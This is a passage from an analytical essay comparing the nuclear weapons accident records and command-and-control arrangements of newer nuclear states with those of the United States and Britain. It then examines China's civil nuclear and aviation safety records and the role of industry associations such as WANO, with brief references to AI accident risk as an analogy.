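Pakistan protested loudly and did nothing else. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) mentions later reports that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. Waltz's side could take this as another case of nuclear states being careful with each other. However, Pakistan had very little time to decide while the missile was in the air, and by the time it could weigh a response, it could see that the missile was unarmed and had done little damage. India made the decision harder by saying nothing for two days. A 1991 agreement obliges each country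 to tell the other promptly about accidental airspace violations, but India reportedly didn't use the hotline between the two armies.

The timing was also lucky. During the 2019 crisis over Kashmir, India reportedly threatened to strike Pakistan with missiles unless it returned a captured pilot. Pakistan could easily have mistaken a stray missile that week for the first of those strikes.

In August 2022 the Indian government dismissed the three officers, a group captain and two wing commanders according to The Tribune. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the internal inquiry and repeated its demand for a joint one (*Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident*). Punishing the officers may make other crews more careful, but it may also make them less willing to report their own near misses, which is one of Sagan's reasons for doubting how well organisations learn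 from accidents.

The launch may not belong in a count of nuclear accidents. According to Scientific American's *India’s Inadvertent Missile Launch Underscores the Risk of Accidental Nuclear Warfare*, BrahMos apparently can't carry a nuclear warhead, so the launch would not have qualified for the American list. If we count it anyway, we should also add American accidents that the Defense Department left out. The deadliest of these was a fire in a Titan II silo at Searcy, Arkansas, which killed 53 people in 1965. Still, Clary thinks the BrahMos launch may be the first time one nuclear power has accidentally fired a cruise or ballistic missile into another's territory. In that respect it was more dangerous than most of the 32 American accidents, which were unlikely to be mistaken for an attack.

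### Other newcomers

Sagan describes two other accidents with conventional weapons. In 1988 an ammunition dump at Ojheri, near the Pakistani city of Rawalpindi, blew up, apparently after a rocket exploded during loading. Some Pakistani decision-makers feared that an Indian attack had begun. In January 2001 the manager of an Indian missile plant was showing a Milan anti-tank missile to the country's defence secretary when he accidentally touched the start button. Nobody had disconnected the circuitry, and the missile killed the programme's quality control officer. These accidents suggest careless habits, but armies everywhere have accidents with ammunition. Sagan doesn't compare these cases with the American record for conventional weapons, so they don't show that India and Pakistan are worse.

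Iraq never finished a nuclear bomb, but its design is the strongest evidence that a newcomer might build an unsafe one. UN inspectors who studied documents they had seized in Iraq concluded that the bomb would always be on the verge of going off, because its core held so much weapon-grade uranium. One inspector said they would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. *Building Saddam Hussein’s Bomb* (New York Times Magazine, 1992), which quotes the inspectors without naming them, adds that even a partial explosion would have been as powerful as twenty lorry-loads of TNT.

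The Iraqis might have fixed this. By May 1990 they had gone through five versions of the design and were still far from having enough uranium for a bomb. The first American bombs were not safe either. In August 1945 the crew carrying the Hiroshima bomb waited until after take-off to load its explosive charge, because a crash on the runway could have caused a nuclear explosion. Iraq's design may have been no worse than the American one at the same stage, but Iraq could draw on 45 years of other countries' experience.

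China's 1966 test with a live warhead was a deliberate risk, so it doesn't count as an accident. There is no official Chinese list of accidents to compare with the American one. North Korea is so closed that a fire in one of its warhead stores could easily go unnoticed abroad.

### Accidents per warhead

One way to allow for exposure is to count weapon-years, with one warhead in existence for one year counting as one weapon-year. The US government has since declassified its yearly stockpile totals, which add up to about 600,000 weapon-years for 1950 to 1980. With 32 accidents, that is roughly one accident per 19,000 weapon-years.

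India and Pakistan don't publish their totals, so their exposure is a rough estimate. Scientific American put their combined arsenals at more than 300 weapons in 2022. If the arsenals grew steadily from almost nothing in 1998, they averaged about 150 weapons over those 24 years, which gives 3,600 weapon-years. The period since 2022 adds about 1,400, for a total of around 5,000.

At the American rate, 5,000 weapon-years would produce about 0.27 accidents. The chance of no accidents would be e<sup>−0.27</sup>, or 76%. We should therefore expect a clean record even if Indian and Pakistani crews are no more careful than American crews were.

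They could also be much less careful, since a record with no accidents rules out only high accident rates. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate *r* per weapon-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* weapon-years is e<sup>−*rN*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than 3/*N* (the "rule of three"). For India and Pakistan, with 5,000 weapon-years, that limit is about one accident per 1,700 weapon-years, or eleven times the American rate. Their warheads could be ten times as accident-prone as American ones were, and we could not tell from the record.

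The American accident rate fell sharply over time, which the average does not show. In the 1950s the United States had 19 accidents in about 36,000 weapon-years, or one per 1,900. From 1969 to 1980 it had one accident in more than 300,000 weapon-years.

If India and Pakistan had matched the American accident rate of the 1950s, we would expect them to have had 2.7 accidents by now, and the chance of their having had none would be only 7%. If they really have had none, this is moderately good evidence that they have handled their weapons more safely than the United States did in its early years. It is almost no evidence of how they compare with the United States after 1968. Their accident rate could be more than a hundred times the later American rate, which is based on a single accident, and they could still have a clean record.

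### Accidents per country

The newer nuclear states look far safer if we count accidents per country instead of per warhead. The United States had 32 accidents in 31 years, or about one a year. India and Pakistan have no accidents on record in the 28 years since their 1998 tests, which makes 56 country-years. At the American rate, they would have had about 58. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on their rate is one accident per country every 19 years. That is about a nineteenth of the American rate, so luck can't plausibly explain the gap.

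Both calculations use the same accidents, so the answer depends on whether the denominator is warheads or countries. Accidents per warhead better indicate how well a country looks after each weapon. Accidents per country are more relevant when another state is about to acquire the bomb, because they indicate how much risk a typical new owner adds. A state with 100 warheads might have five times as many accidents per warhead as the United States did and still have far fewer in total.

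This advantage comes from having a small arsenal, not from managing it well, so it would shrink as the arsenal grew. It also matters less for the risk of a mistaken launch in a crisis, because one faulty radar can cause a false alarm however many warheads the country owns.

### Flights and storage

Weapon-years are a crude measure too, because a warhead that sits in a bunker for a year has far fewer chances of an accident than one that spends the year on a bomber. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 American accidents. The US Army also had nuclear weapons, but it had none of the accidents on the list.

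Much of the flying was for airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. According to the Center for Defense Information, the United States sometimes had 50 or more B-52s on airborne alert in the early 1960s. Fifty planes in the air all year would log about 440,000 flight hours. The bombers that crashed at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule were all on airborne alert missions.

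The United States ended airborne alert in 1968, partly because of Palomares and Thule, and had only one more accident on the list over the next twelve years. Ending the alert can't account for all of the decline, because engineers had also added safety devices after Goldsboro. But the stockpile stayed above 24,000 warheads throughout, so the number of warheads clearly didn't drive the accidents.

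Ideally, we would compare accidents per flight or per road journey, but India and Pakistan don't publish those figures. If they rarely move their warheads, their clean record is even weaker evidence of careful handling. They would still deserve some credit, because keeping warheads in storage is also a safety measure. The United States could have done the same earlier, but more of its bombers would have been exposed to a surprise attack.

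Separate storage also complicates the comparison. The nuclear material in early American bombs came in a removable capsule, which crews usually kept out of the bomb. In twelve of the first thirteen accidents on the list, no bomb had a live capsule inside, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. These accidents still killed people, but counting them alongside Goldsboro exaggerates how often the United States came close to a nuclear explosion.

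Keeping warheads off missiles in peacetime makes accidents rarer and less serious in India, and probably in Pakistan. It also makes their accident records a poor guide to the risk in a crisis. Those records cover mostly quiet years, whereas the American record includes years of high alert, when the risk was greatest.

### Secrecy

The American count grew as the government released more information. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) recounts that the Defense Department's first public list, in 1968, had 17 accidents, and that the total rose to 27 in 1977 and later to 32. The department's researchers later decided that two of the original 17 were not serious enough to count. So in 1968 the public knew of at most 15 of the 31 accidents that the final list dates to that year or earlier. Military commanders had better information. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents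 and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a restricted circular from the 1960s that is now online, was meant to update them quarterly.

Even the final list may be too short. Maggelet and Oskins note that it omits four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962, although the department had told the press about at least two of them. According to *Newsweek*, President Kennedy heard soon after taking office in 1961 that there had been more than 60 accidents. Looser definitions give far higher numbers. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons had been in some kind of incident between 1950 and 1968.

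There is little reason to think that the newer nuclear states are more open than the United States was in 1968. India's first nuclear submarine reportedly suffered a crippling accident, and the government refused to give details. According to Sagan, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board lost his job when he identified safety problems at the country's power reactors. When Sagan wrote in 2001, Pakistan had no independent body to check its military planners and weapons scientists.

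By a rough calculation, if India and Pakistan had accidents at the American rate of the 1950s, the chance that they would have had none was 7%. If only half of their accidents became public, as in the United States in 1968, the chance that we would know of none rises to 26%. If only a quarter became public, it rises to about 50%, and the lack of known accidents is no longer useful evidence that their accident rate has been lower than that of the United States in the 1950s.

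Some weapons accidents are easier to keep secret than others. A fire in a remote depot is easy to conceal, but a bomber crash that scatters plutonium over a foreign village is not. We know so much about American accidents partly because some happened in other countries. An accidental nuclear explosion would be the hardest to hide, because other governments monitor the world for nuclear tests. We can be fairly sure that no newcomer has had one, but the pioneers haven't had one either.

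## Did newer nuclear states have weaker control over their weapons?

The newer nuclear states' accident records are too short to show how well these countries look after their weapons, but outsiders know a fair amount about who in each country could fire them. In peacetime, most of these states control their weapons more tightly than the United States and Britain did for much of the Cold War. In a crisis, Pakistan and probably North Korea would quickly loosen that control by giving complete weapons to officers with little practice in handling them.

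### Always and never

Leaders want a nuclear weapon to always work when they order its use and to never go off otherwise. Political scientists call this the always/never problem. Measures that serve one aim often undermine the other.

A government can make its bombs harder to steal or misuse by keeping the cores in one building and the other parts in another, since a thief or a rogue officer would have to break into both. But if assembly takes two hours and enemy missiles arrive in ten minutes, the government could lose its bombs before anyone puts them together. An enemy might also kill the leader or cut the telephone lines, leaving nobody able to order a strike. Strategists call this decapitation. The government could guard against both dangers by giving its squadrons complete bombs and letting commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, but then little except the commanders'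 discipline would prevent an unauthorised attack.

Coded locks (PALs) make the trade-off less painful, because officers can hold a complete weapon without being able to arm it. But the code still has to reach them during a war. PALs also only delay someone who has the weapon and plenty of time, as Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out. (NC3 is short for nuclear command, control and communications.)

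Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision to fire and the physical means of firing to themselves. Under delegative control, commanders in the field hold weapons that they could fire without help from above, even if they aren't permitted to. A British submarine crew, for example, has everything it needs to launch its missiles, though it has no right to start a nuclear war.

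### Feaver and the optimists

Peter Feaver applied the always/never problem to new nuclear states in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Reliable information about their command systems was scarce, so he reasoned from general principles. The superpowers had spent almost without limit on command and control, but a poorer state might have to choose between more weapons and better control over the ones it had. It would also have more reason to fear a first strike, because a small arsenal close to a nuclear-armed enemy is easier to destroy. Feaver expected this fear to push new nuclear states towards delegative control.

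He also saw an opposing pressure, since a government that distrusts its officers will want to keep the weapons away from them. Many new nuclear states might have both a dangerous neighbour and unreliable generals. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Giles Arceneaux (2019) complains that the older theories, which drew mostly on American experience, did not specify which pressure would prevail.

Like Waltz, Jordan Seng thought that a small arsenal is easier to control. He replied in 1997 that a state with a dozen weapons needs few people to look after them, so its leaders can choose those people carefully and give them simple procedures. It can also hide the weapons to protect them, so it has less need to let officers fire in a hurry.

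The risk that someone tries to misuse a weapon depends heavily on how many people handle the weapons. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people handle a superpower's weapons, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of trying to misuse one. The chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is 63%. If a small state had 1,000 handlers who were each ten times as likely to try, the chance would be only about 10%.

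David Karl argued that new nuclear states need not copy the superpowers. *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia* (Karl, 2001) later tested the idea on India and Pakistan. India's leaders said they wanted to deter an attack and had no plans to fight a nuclear war, so they could delay retaliation and manage with a modest command system. Optimists also see an advantage in having no advanced warning system, because a false alarm from such a system could lead a state to launch its missiles.

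People can also raise false alarms. In May 1998, after a false warning of an air strike, Pakistan armed strike aircraft, deployed missiles aimed at India and brought its nuclear tests forward by a day. Karl accepts that this episode gives the pessimists some support.

Feaver replied that secrecy stops organisations from learning. A central command that hides its weapons from almost everyone may have "grave misconceptions about what their arsenals can and cannot do". Hidden weapons also have to be brought out to be useful in a war. Soldiers who had never handled a warhead might have to assemble it, drive it to a launch site and perhaps fire it within days. Pessimists cite reports that Israel decided to arm its weapons in confusion and haste during the 1973 war.

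Seng and Karl are more convincing about ordinary periods, and Feaver is more convincing about crises. A state's arsenal could be very safe for thirty years and then become very dangerous during a week-long crisis.

### The pioneers at the same stage

The United States began with a system much like the one India later chose. From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs, while the Air Force had the planes. President Truman first handed complete bombs to the military in 1951, during the Korean War, and control loosened further as the Soviet threat grew. According to Narang, American battlefield weapons in Europe had few physical safeguards against unauthorised use until coded locks called PALs arrived in the 1960s. Bomber crews on airborne alert could physically drop their bombs, and submarine crews could launch their missiles even if they lost contact with Washington.

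In December 1960, Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress. He saw allied fighter planes on alert, carrying American nuclear bombs and guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The United States had by then been a nuclear power for fifteen years. In 2001, about fourteen years after Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, the US Defense Department thought the country probably stored them as separate components, according to Karl. By this measure, Pakistan had much tighter control over its weapons than the United States did at the same stage.

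Britain relied on its officers even more. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* describes how a committee of senior officers arranged for the Royal Air Force to hold every part of the bombs. The air force kept the cores in special locked containers in a separate compound, but the bombs had no electronic locks, and the chief of the air staff could order the bombers to take off without the prime minister's approval. Crews armed the bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until Britain retired its last air-dropped bombs in 1998.

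Britain's submarines, which now carry its whole arsenal, have no coded locks either. Each has a safe containing a letter from the prime minister, with instructions for the captain in case the crew can no longer reach the government. The Ministry of Defence argues that coded locks would be irrelevant on a submarine, because so many people have to act together to launch a missile. Britain was rich, stable and in close contact with the Americans, so it could have had better locks but chose not to. A newcomer without them therefore isn't necessarily incompetent.

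Delegation may also be riskier in some countries than in others. Narang distinguishes governments that delegate because they trust their crews and procedures from those that delegate because they expect to lose contact once a war starts. He puts the United States during the Cold War, Britain and probably France in the first group. He thinks Pakistan may briefly have been in the second after its 1998 tests and during the Kargil war, when it had no dedicated command system.

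### Coups and upheavals

A government can also lose control of its weapons involuntarily, such as in a coup. On 22 April 1961, four French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. France had a nuclear device at Reggane, its test site in the Algerian Sahara, and exploded it on 25 April, shortly before the coup collapsed. According to many accounts, the French government ordered the test to keep the device away from the rebels. The explosion was much weaker than planned, which would fit a rushed test, but new designs can also underperform for other reasons. The rebels probably couldn't have used the device as a weapon, though they could have bargained with it.

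China also had two scares. In early 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, the military commander in Xinjiang, Wang Enmao, reportedly threatened to seize the Lop Nor nuclear test base unless Beijing restrained radicals who were attacking him. In October 1969, when Chinese leaders feared a Soviet strike, Defence Minister Lin Biao put the armed forces on alert, apparently including the small missile force, before Mao had approved the order. Historians disagree about whether Lin exceeded his authority. The Soviet Union could have mistaken the alert for preparations to attack.

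France was in its second year as a nuclear state in 1961, and China was in its third in 1967 and its sixth in 1969. These cases give some support to the idea that the early years are dangerous. But the danger came from a colonial war and a political purge, and neither had much to do with how many countries already had the bomb. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Arceneaux and Feaver link the Cultural Revolution to China's tight central control, but find no sign that the putsch led France to tighten control as much.

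China still has some of the tightest controls of any nuclear state. It has traditionally kept warheads away from missiles, in a central depot and a few regional ones. The chair of the Central Military Commission apparently has to approve each move towards readiness. Missile units practise attaching warheads and firing the missiles after a simulated nuclear attack. China accepts a greater risk that its weapons will fail when needed in return for a smaller risk that somebody will misuse them.

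### India's civilians

India takes civilian control further than almost any other country. Arceneaux reports that, at least until the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the cores, a defence research agency held the detonators, and the armed forces had only the planes and missiles. None of them could have used a weapon alone. The prime minister has to give separate orders to arm the weapons, disperse them, attach them to missiles or aircraft, and release them to the military. There is probably a coded lock as well.

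For many years, India's weak point was planning for the prime minister's death. Karl recounts that when V. P. Singh took office in late 1989, he found no formal procedure for deciding what to do after an attack on Delhi. "This is scary," he told an aide. Officials then wrote instructions and left them with a military commander, who was to open them in a nuclear war. Until 1995 India apparently kept all its warhead components at one site near Mumbai, which protected them well against rogue officers but left them very vulnerable to an enemy attack.

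India's generals also had little chance to prepare, and three years after the 1998 tests, military units had still not rehearsed the nuclear operations they might have to carry out. The man who was army chief during the tests called India's systems for dealing with nuclear weapons "anything but robust". India had accepted a greater risk that its weapons would not work when ordered in return for a lower risk of accidental or unauthorized use. But its soldiers' inexperience could have made accidents more likely if the weapons were ever taken out of storage.

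India's newer missiles may weaken these arrangements. They come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, so civilians can no longer keep warheads and missiles apart. Arceneaux expects codes and strict civilian command to serve the same purpose. The former Indian officials he interviewed agree, though they have an interest in presenting the arsenal as secure. Narang is less sure and thinks India may move towards handing weapons to the military earlier, perhaps as soon as a submarine goes to sea.

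### Pakistan and North Korea in a crisis

In Pakistan, the prime minister officially chairs the National Command Authority, which has overseen the arsenal since 2000, but the army runs it. Arceneaux traces the army's control to 1977, when General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Zulfikar Ali Bhutto and took over the nuclear programme. Bhutto's daughter, Benazir, had to promise not to change nuclear policy before she could become prime minister in 1988.

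Pakistan has taken precautions with its weapons under military rule. It keeps its warheads partly disassembled, screens nuclear staff every two years and uses locks that need a twelve-digit code. It tightened security after A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad. But analysts think each weapon's parts are kept within ten kilometres of each other, and teams on the bases can probably bypass the locks. Feroz Khan, a former official of the division that runs the arsenal, says the people holding the weapons must be able to launch even if no orders arrive.

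The threat of an Indian invasion gives Pakistan a reason to loosen central control over its nuclear weapons. If Indian tanks crossed the border, Pakistan might want to use its short-range Nasr missiles before Indian troops overran them or jammed its communications. Narang warns that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a Nasr battery might have to judge whether the country was about to fall. This possibility is part of the deterrent, since India has more reason not to invade if nobody can be sure what the brigadiers will do.

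Under this arrangement, which Arceneaux calls conditional control, leaders keep sole control of the weapons in peacetime but, early in a crisis, give officers the ability to fire them. Some dangers are greater under conditional control than under either assertive or delegative control. An enemy may see crews attaching warheads and decide to strike first. The military also gains influence over nuclear decisions just as politicians are trying to calm the crisis.

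North Korea probably has conditional control too, though much less is known about it. Under a 2013 law, only the supreme commander could give the final order to use nuclear weapons. A September 2022 law kept Kim Jong Un in sole command but requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. It also allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership appears imminent.

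Narang had written three years earlier that such a plan would not be irrational for Kim, who could easily lose contact with his missile units at the start of a war. There were rumours that North Korea had once relied on its mobile phone network to send nuclear orders. No outsider knows whether the 2022 law describes a working system. Kim has reason to announce one whether or not it exists, because doing so makes killing him look less attractive.

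### What decides the choice

Arceneaux tries to determine which pressure prevails by asking three questions. Is a much stronger conventional army within easy reach of the state's territory? Does the state's government face serious threats at home? If the answer to both is no, how independent are its armed forces?

| Stronger enemy nearby? | Serious threat at home? | Expected control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
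| Yes | No | Delegative | France in the Cold War |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional | Pakistan |
| No | Yes | Assertive | South Africa |
| No | No, and the military has much independence | Delegative | Britain |
| No | No, and the military has little independence | Assertive | India |

The scheme fits nine of his ten cases, but that fit depends partly on judgement calls. China defeated India in 1962, but Arceneaux doesn't count China as an overwhelming threat because the Himalayas lie between the two countries. If he did, his scheme would wrongly predict that India delegates in peacetime.

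Narang puts more weight on strategy. A state that plans to use nuclear weapons first, to stop an invasion, has to hand them over to its forces early, whereas a state that plans only to retaliate can wait. The two explanations overlap, since Pakistan plans for first use mainly because India's army is stronger. Britain fits Arceneaux's explanation better, because it plans to use its weapons late but gives its crews the means to fire them even in peacetime.

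Thirty years after his original article, Feaver and Arceneaux tested his ideas in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. They found that fear of a nuclear first strike explains little about how states control their weapons, because China and India kept assertive control despite facing nuclear-armed rivals. Fear of a conventional invasion explains more. Habit matters too, since Britain kept delegative control after the Soviet Union collapsed, and France probably did as well. They concede that the optimists have been right so far that no regional nuclear power would have an accidental or unauthorised nuclear launch. The pessimists were right that some of these states would adopt risky arrangements.

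When a state acquired nuclear weapons explains very little about how strictly it controls them. India and Pakistan got theirs within about a year of each other, but civilian politicians control India's weapons and keep the army away from them, while in Pakistan the army is in charge and shuts politicians out. South Africa entered in 1979, after Israel and before Pakistan, and had some of the strictest controls of any nuclear state. It stored each of its six bombs as two halves in separate vaults, and the president had to send orders through two ministers before anyone could assemble one. The United States and Britain, two of the first three nuclear states, let their crews hold usable weapons in peacetime.

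New nuclear states do seem to have weaker control over their weapons for a while. India in 1989 and Pakistan in 1998 had weapons but not yet proper procedures for using them. A late entrant could in principle avoid this by studying earlier nuclear states, but Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in another chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, doubt that states reliably learn such lessons. Much of the relevant information is secret, and many of the people who can see it are military officers who tend to favour offensive plans.

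### The next owners

Narang and Sagan worry most about personalist dictators, rulers constrained by few institutions. They ask what would have happened if Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 had happened in North Korea. American commanders stayed calm because other warning systems showed no missile, the operators in Hawaii quickly admitted their mistake, and nobody in Washington expected an attack. North Korea has no warning satellites to check its radar, its officials can be killed for making mistakes, and in 2018 it had reason to fear an American strike.

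Late entry may be linked to personalist dictatorship. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build nuclear weapons. Narang and Sagan report that only personalist dictatorships have signed the treaty and then tried to build them. The treaty may therefore have discouraged the more cautious states and left a worse set of candidates. Personalist dictators are also less likely to succeed, because they tend to weaken the organisations that a large scientific project needs. Iraq, Libya and Syria failed, but North Korea succeeded.

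The pattern would change if American allies stopped trusting the United States to protect them. Narang and Sagan list South Korea, Japan and Germany as possible nuclear states alongside Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Japan would be a very late entrant, but it is a stable island democracy with firm civilian control of its armed forces. By Arceneaux's three questions, its command system would probably look more like India's than North Korea's.

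## Have latecomers become safe in civil nuclear power and aviation?

The newer nuclear states have few warheads and are secretive about them, so their accident records can't settle much. Civil nuclear power and aviation are easier to study, because companies run reactors and airliners every day and other countries usually notice when one fails badly. They also include a late entrant, China, that has become very large. China connected its first power reactor to the grid in 1991, 37 years after the Soviet Union connected the world's first. By the end of 2025 it had 59 commercial reactors, according to *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

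### Why people expect accidents in China

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, described the usual reasoning in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research. A free press, an active civil society and strong democratic institutions make it harder for companies and officials to hide safety violations. China may lack these protections, and as a developing country it may also adopt technology faster than it can regulate it. People who argue this way usually cite the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident in the Soviet Union and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

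In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Washington think tank CNAS apply the argument to AI and claim that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. They point out that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at an obscure power station. They blame a flawed design and a failure of simple safety measures, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, the newsletter writer Joe presents their work with the argument that restricting China's chips may make an AI disaster less likely.

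Chernobyl and Bhopal are weaker evidence about latecomers than they seem. The Soviet Union was a pioneer of nuclear power, and the Bhopal plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company with decades of experience. Chernobyl does support the worry about secrecy, and Bhopal supports the worry about weak regulation. But a reactor also partly melted down at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, and three melted down at Fukushima in 2011. Japan was by then a rich democracy that had run power reactors for more than forty years.

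Official thinking in China has also changed since 2023. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that a new Chinese standards roadmap reflects growing concern about people abusing open-source models and about humans losing control of AI. The roadmap doesn't show whether Chinese AI development has become safer in practice.

### 407 reactor-years

*Reputation Collectives* (Ding and Li, 2026), which the *Review of International Political Economy* accepted in January 2026, examines how China came to have a good safety record in some dangerous industries when many analysts expected the opposite. It uses case studies of nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals to examine how international industry associations influenced Chinese safety standards. Ding and Li use safety data and interviews, but they could not interview Chinese practitioners.

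By the end of 2020, Chinese power reactors had run for 407 reactor-years without an event above level 2 on the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The Hong Kong Security Bureau's *What is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* explains that levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and events with no safety significance are rated 0, below the scale. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the last. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7s. According to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, the scale also covers events that harm nobody but in which safety measures did not work as intended. At level 2, for example, a worker might have received more radiation than the yearly legal limit.

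Major accidents are so rare that most countries would have a clean record over 407 reactor-years, as China does. By the end of 2020, the world's power reactors had run for about 18,700 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the major accidents, the world rate is roughly one per 6,200 reactor-years. By the rule of three, China's record rules out only rates above one per 136 reactor-years, or about 46 times the world rate.

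China has probably added about 270 reactor-years since 2020. In April 2026 the head of its nuclear regulator still described its safety record as strong (Hou 2026, *China Daily*). The table shows the chance that China would have had no major accident, depending on how dangerous its reactors are.

| China's true accident rate | Chance of none in 407 reactor-years | Chance of none in 680 reactor-years |
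|---|---|---|
| Same as the world's | 94% | 90% |
| 5 times the world's | 72% | 58% |
| 10 times the world's | 52% | 34% |
| 50 times the world's | 4% | 0.4% |

So even if Chinese reactors were ten times as dangerous as the average, a clean record up to 2020 would still be slightly more likely than not. But the record counts against the most pessimistic view, that a country like China was bound to have a disaster soon.

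Small faults are more informative because they happen much more often. Nuclear operators track measures such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, how much radiation its workers receive, and whether its back-up safety systems are ready to run. Ding and Li report that the share of Chinese results that are better than the industry's advanced standard has nearly doubled since 2008.

The chairman of China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN), a state company, says that its 28 reactors had no unplanned shutdowns in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China Is on Track to Being World’s Top Nuclear Energy Producer*. Suppose that a typical reactor has one every two years. A company with 28 reactors would then expect 14 a year, and its chance of having none would be less than one in a million. If he is right, luck is a poor explanation. But he is describing his own company, and a manager under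 pressure to report zero shutdowns might keep a reactor running when it ought to stop.

Newer reactor designs may also explain the improvement since 2008. China has built most of its reactors since then, and better designs could have raised its scores even if its operators were no more careful. Being able to start with better designs is still an advantage for a late entrant.

### How a reputation collective works

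Ding and Li argue that some industry associations act as "reputation collectives", which help their weakest members because one company's accident damages every member's reputation.

A nuclear operator with an excellent record could lose its business because of another operator's mistake. After Chernobyl, for example, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, although Italy had no reactors of the Chernobyl type. Operators therefore had a selfish reason to care how others ran their plants. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now covers more than 400 reactors.

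WANO has to find the weakest plants before it can help them, but badly run plants have good reason to hide their problems. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that such plants are more willing to hand over safety data if only their peers will see it. WANO therefore works in strict confidence. Managers learn how their plant compares with others, and a low ranking embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they value. The American industry had already tried this after Three Mile Island, when it set up an institute that graded plants and showed the grades to their chief executives at closed meetings. Ding thinks private shaming works better than public shaming in some high-risk industries. If he is right, that weakens the argument that China is dangerous because it lacks a free press, since this method depends on keeping the press out.

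Figures can't show everything, so WANO also sends experts from other operators to review each plant about every four years. At the four-reactor Ningde plant in Fujian, for example, reviewers who do the same jobs elsewhere watch the staff work, question them and tell the managers what to improve. Government inspectors mostly check whether a plant follows the rules, but a visiting shift supervisor may notice that control room staff have got used to ignoring an alarm. The reviewers also pass on some of the tacit knowledge that newcomers lack. But their reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether a plant fixed the problems they found.

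The association then has to get help to the plants that need it most. Until recently, a plant could decline for years between reviews before WANO noticed. In February, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reported that the association had begun to monitor plants continuously. It now collects about 60 indicators every quarter, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing, according to *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* (World Nuclear News). WANO studied more than 1,000 old review reports to learn which signs tend to come before serious trouble, and its chief executive says the data help it decide which reactors need assistance.

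One of China's most serious early nuclear scares happened at Qinshan, the site of its first power reactor. In 1998, staff found damage inside the reactor vessel during a refuelling stop. The reactor stayed shut for about 14 months, and the American company Westinghouse did repairs. The Chinese authorities reportedly said little in public until the following year. The case fits Ding's point that an operator may show other engineers what it won't show the public. It is weaker evidence of a reputation collective, because Westinghouse was a contractor and would have wanted the job even if it didn't care about the industry's reputation.

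WANO can't close a plant. Operators founded it only after a catastrophe, so AI developers may find it hard to copy in time.

### Airlines and chemical plants

Chinese airlines used to have a poor safety record. In 1994 an airliner broke up near Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board, and in 2002 two crashes within a month killed about 240. From 2010 to 2022, Chinese airlines had only two fatal airliner crashes, which killed 44 and 132 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model when it was trying to help India improve its aviation safety.

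This record is much better evidence than the nuclear one because it covers so much more activity. By a rough count, Chinese airlines made at least 40 million flights in those 13 years. If one flight in five million had ended in a fatal crash, which is close to the world rate for jets in that period, we would expect eight fatal crashes. The chance of two or fewer would be a little over 1%. So Chinese airlines were probably safer than average, despite their bad start.

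Ding credits industry associations with much of the important work in aviation too. One airline's crash may make passengers nervous about flying with any airline, so careful airlines have a reason to help careless ones. The airlines' international association, IATA, has audited safety since 2003 and requires its members to pass.

But his account suggests that China got people to report mistakes largely through punishment. American aviation encourages pilots and technicians to report problems and protects them when they do. In China, fear of punishment kept people silent, which was one of the main obstacles to safer flying. According to Ding's early interviews, China solved the problem by punishing people more for not reporting. Sagan worries that staff who expect blame will hide their mistakes, but China's solution suggests that they may still report honestly if the punishment for hiding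 a mistake is worse than the punishment for admitting it. That probably works only where somebody else is likely to discover the mistake, for example from a flight recorder.

The chemical industry fits the theory least well of the three cases. After Bhopal, Canadian producers started Responsible Care, a programme of shared safety and environmental standards that chemical associations in many other countries later adopted. Its motive was much the same as WANO's, but the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that, in the programme's early years, its US members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. Some may have joined to improve their reputations without meeting its standards.

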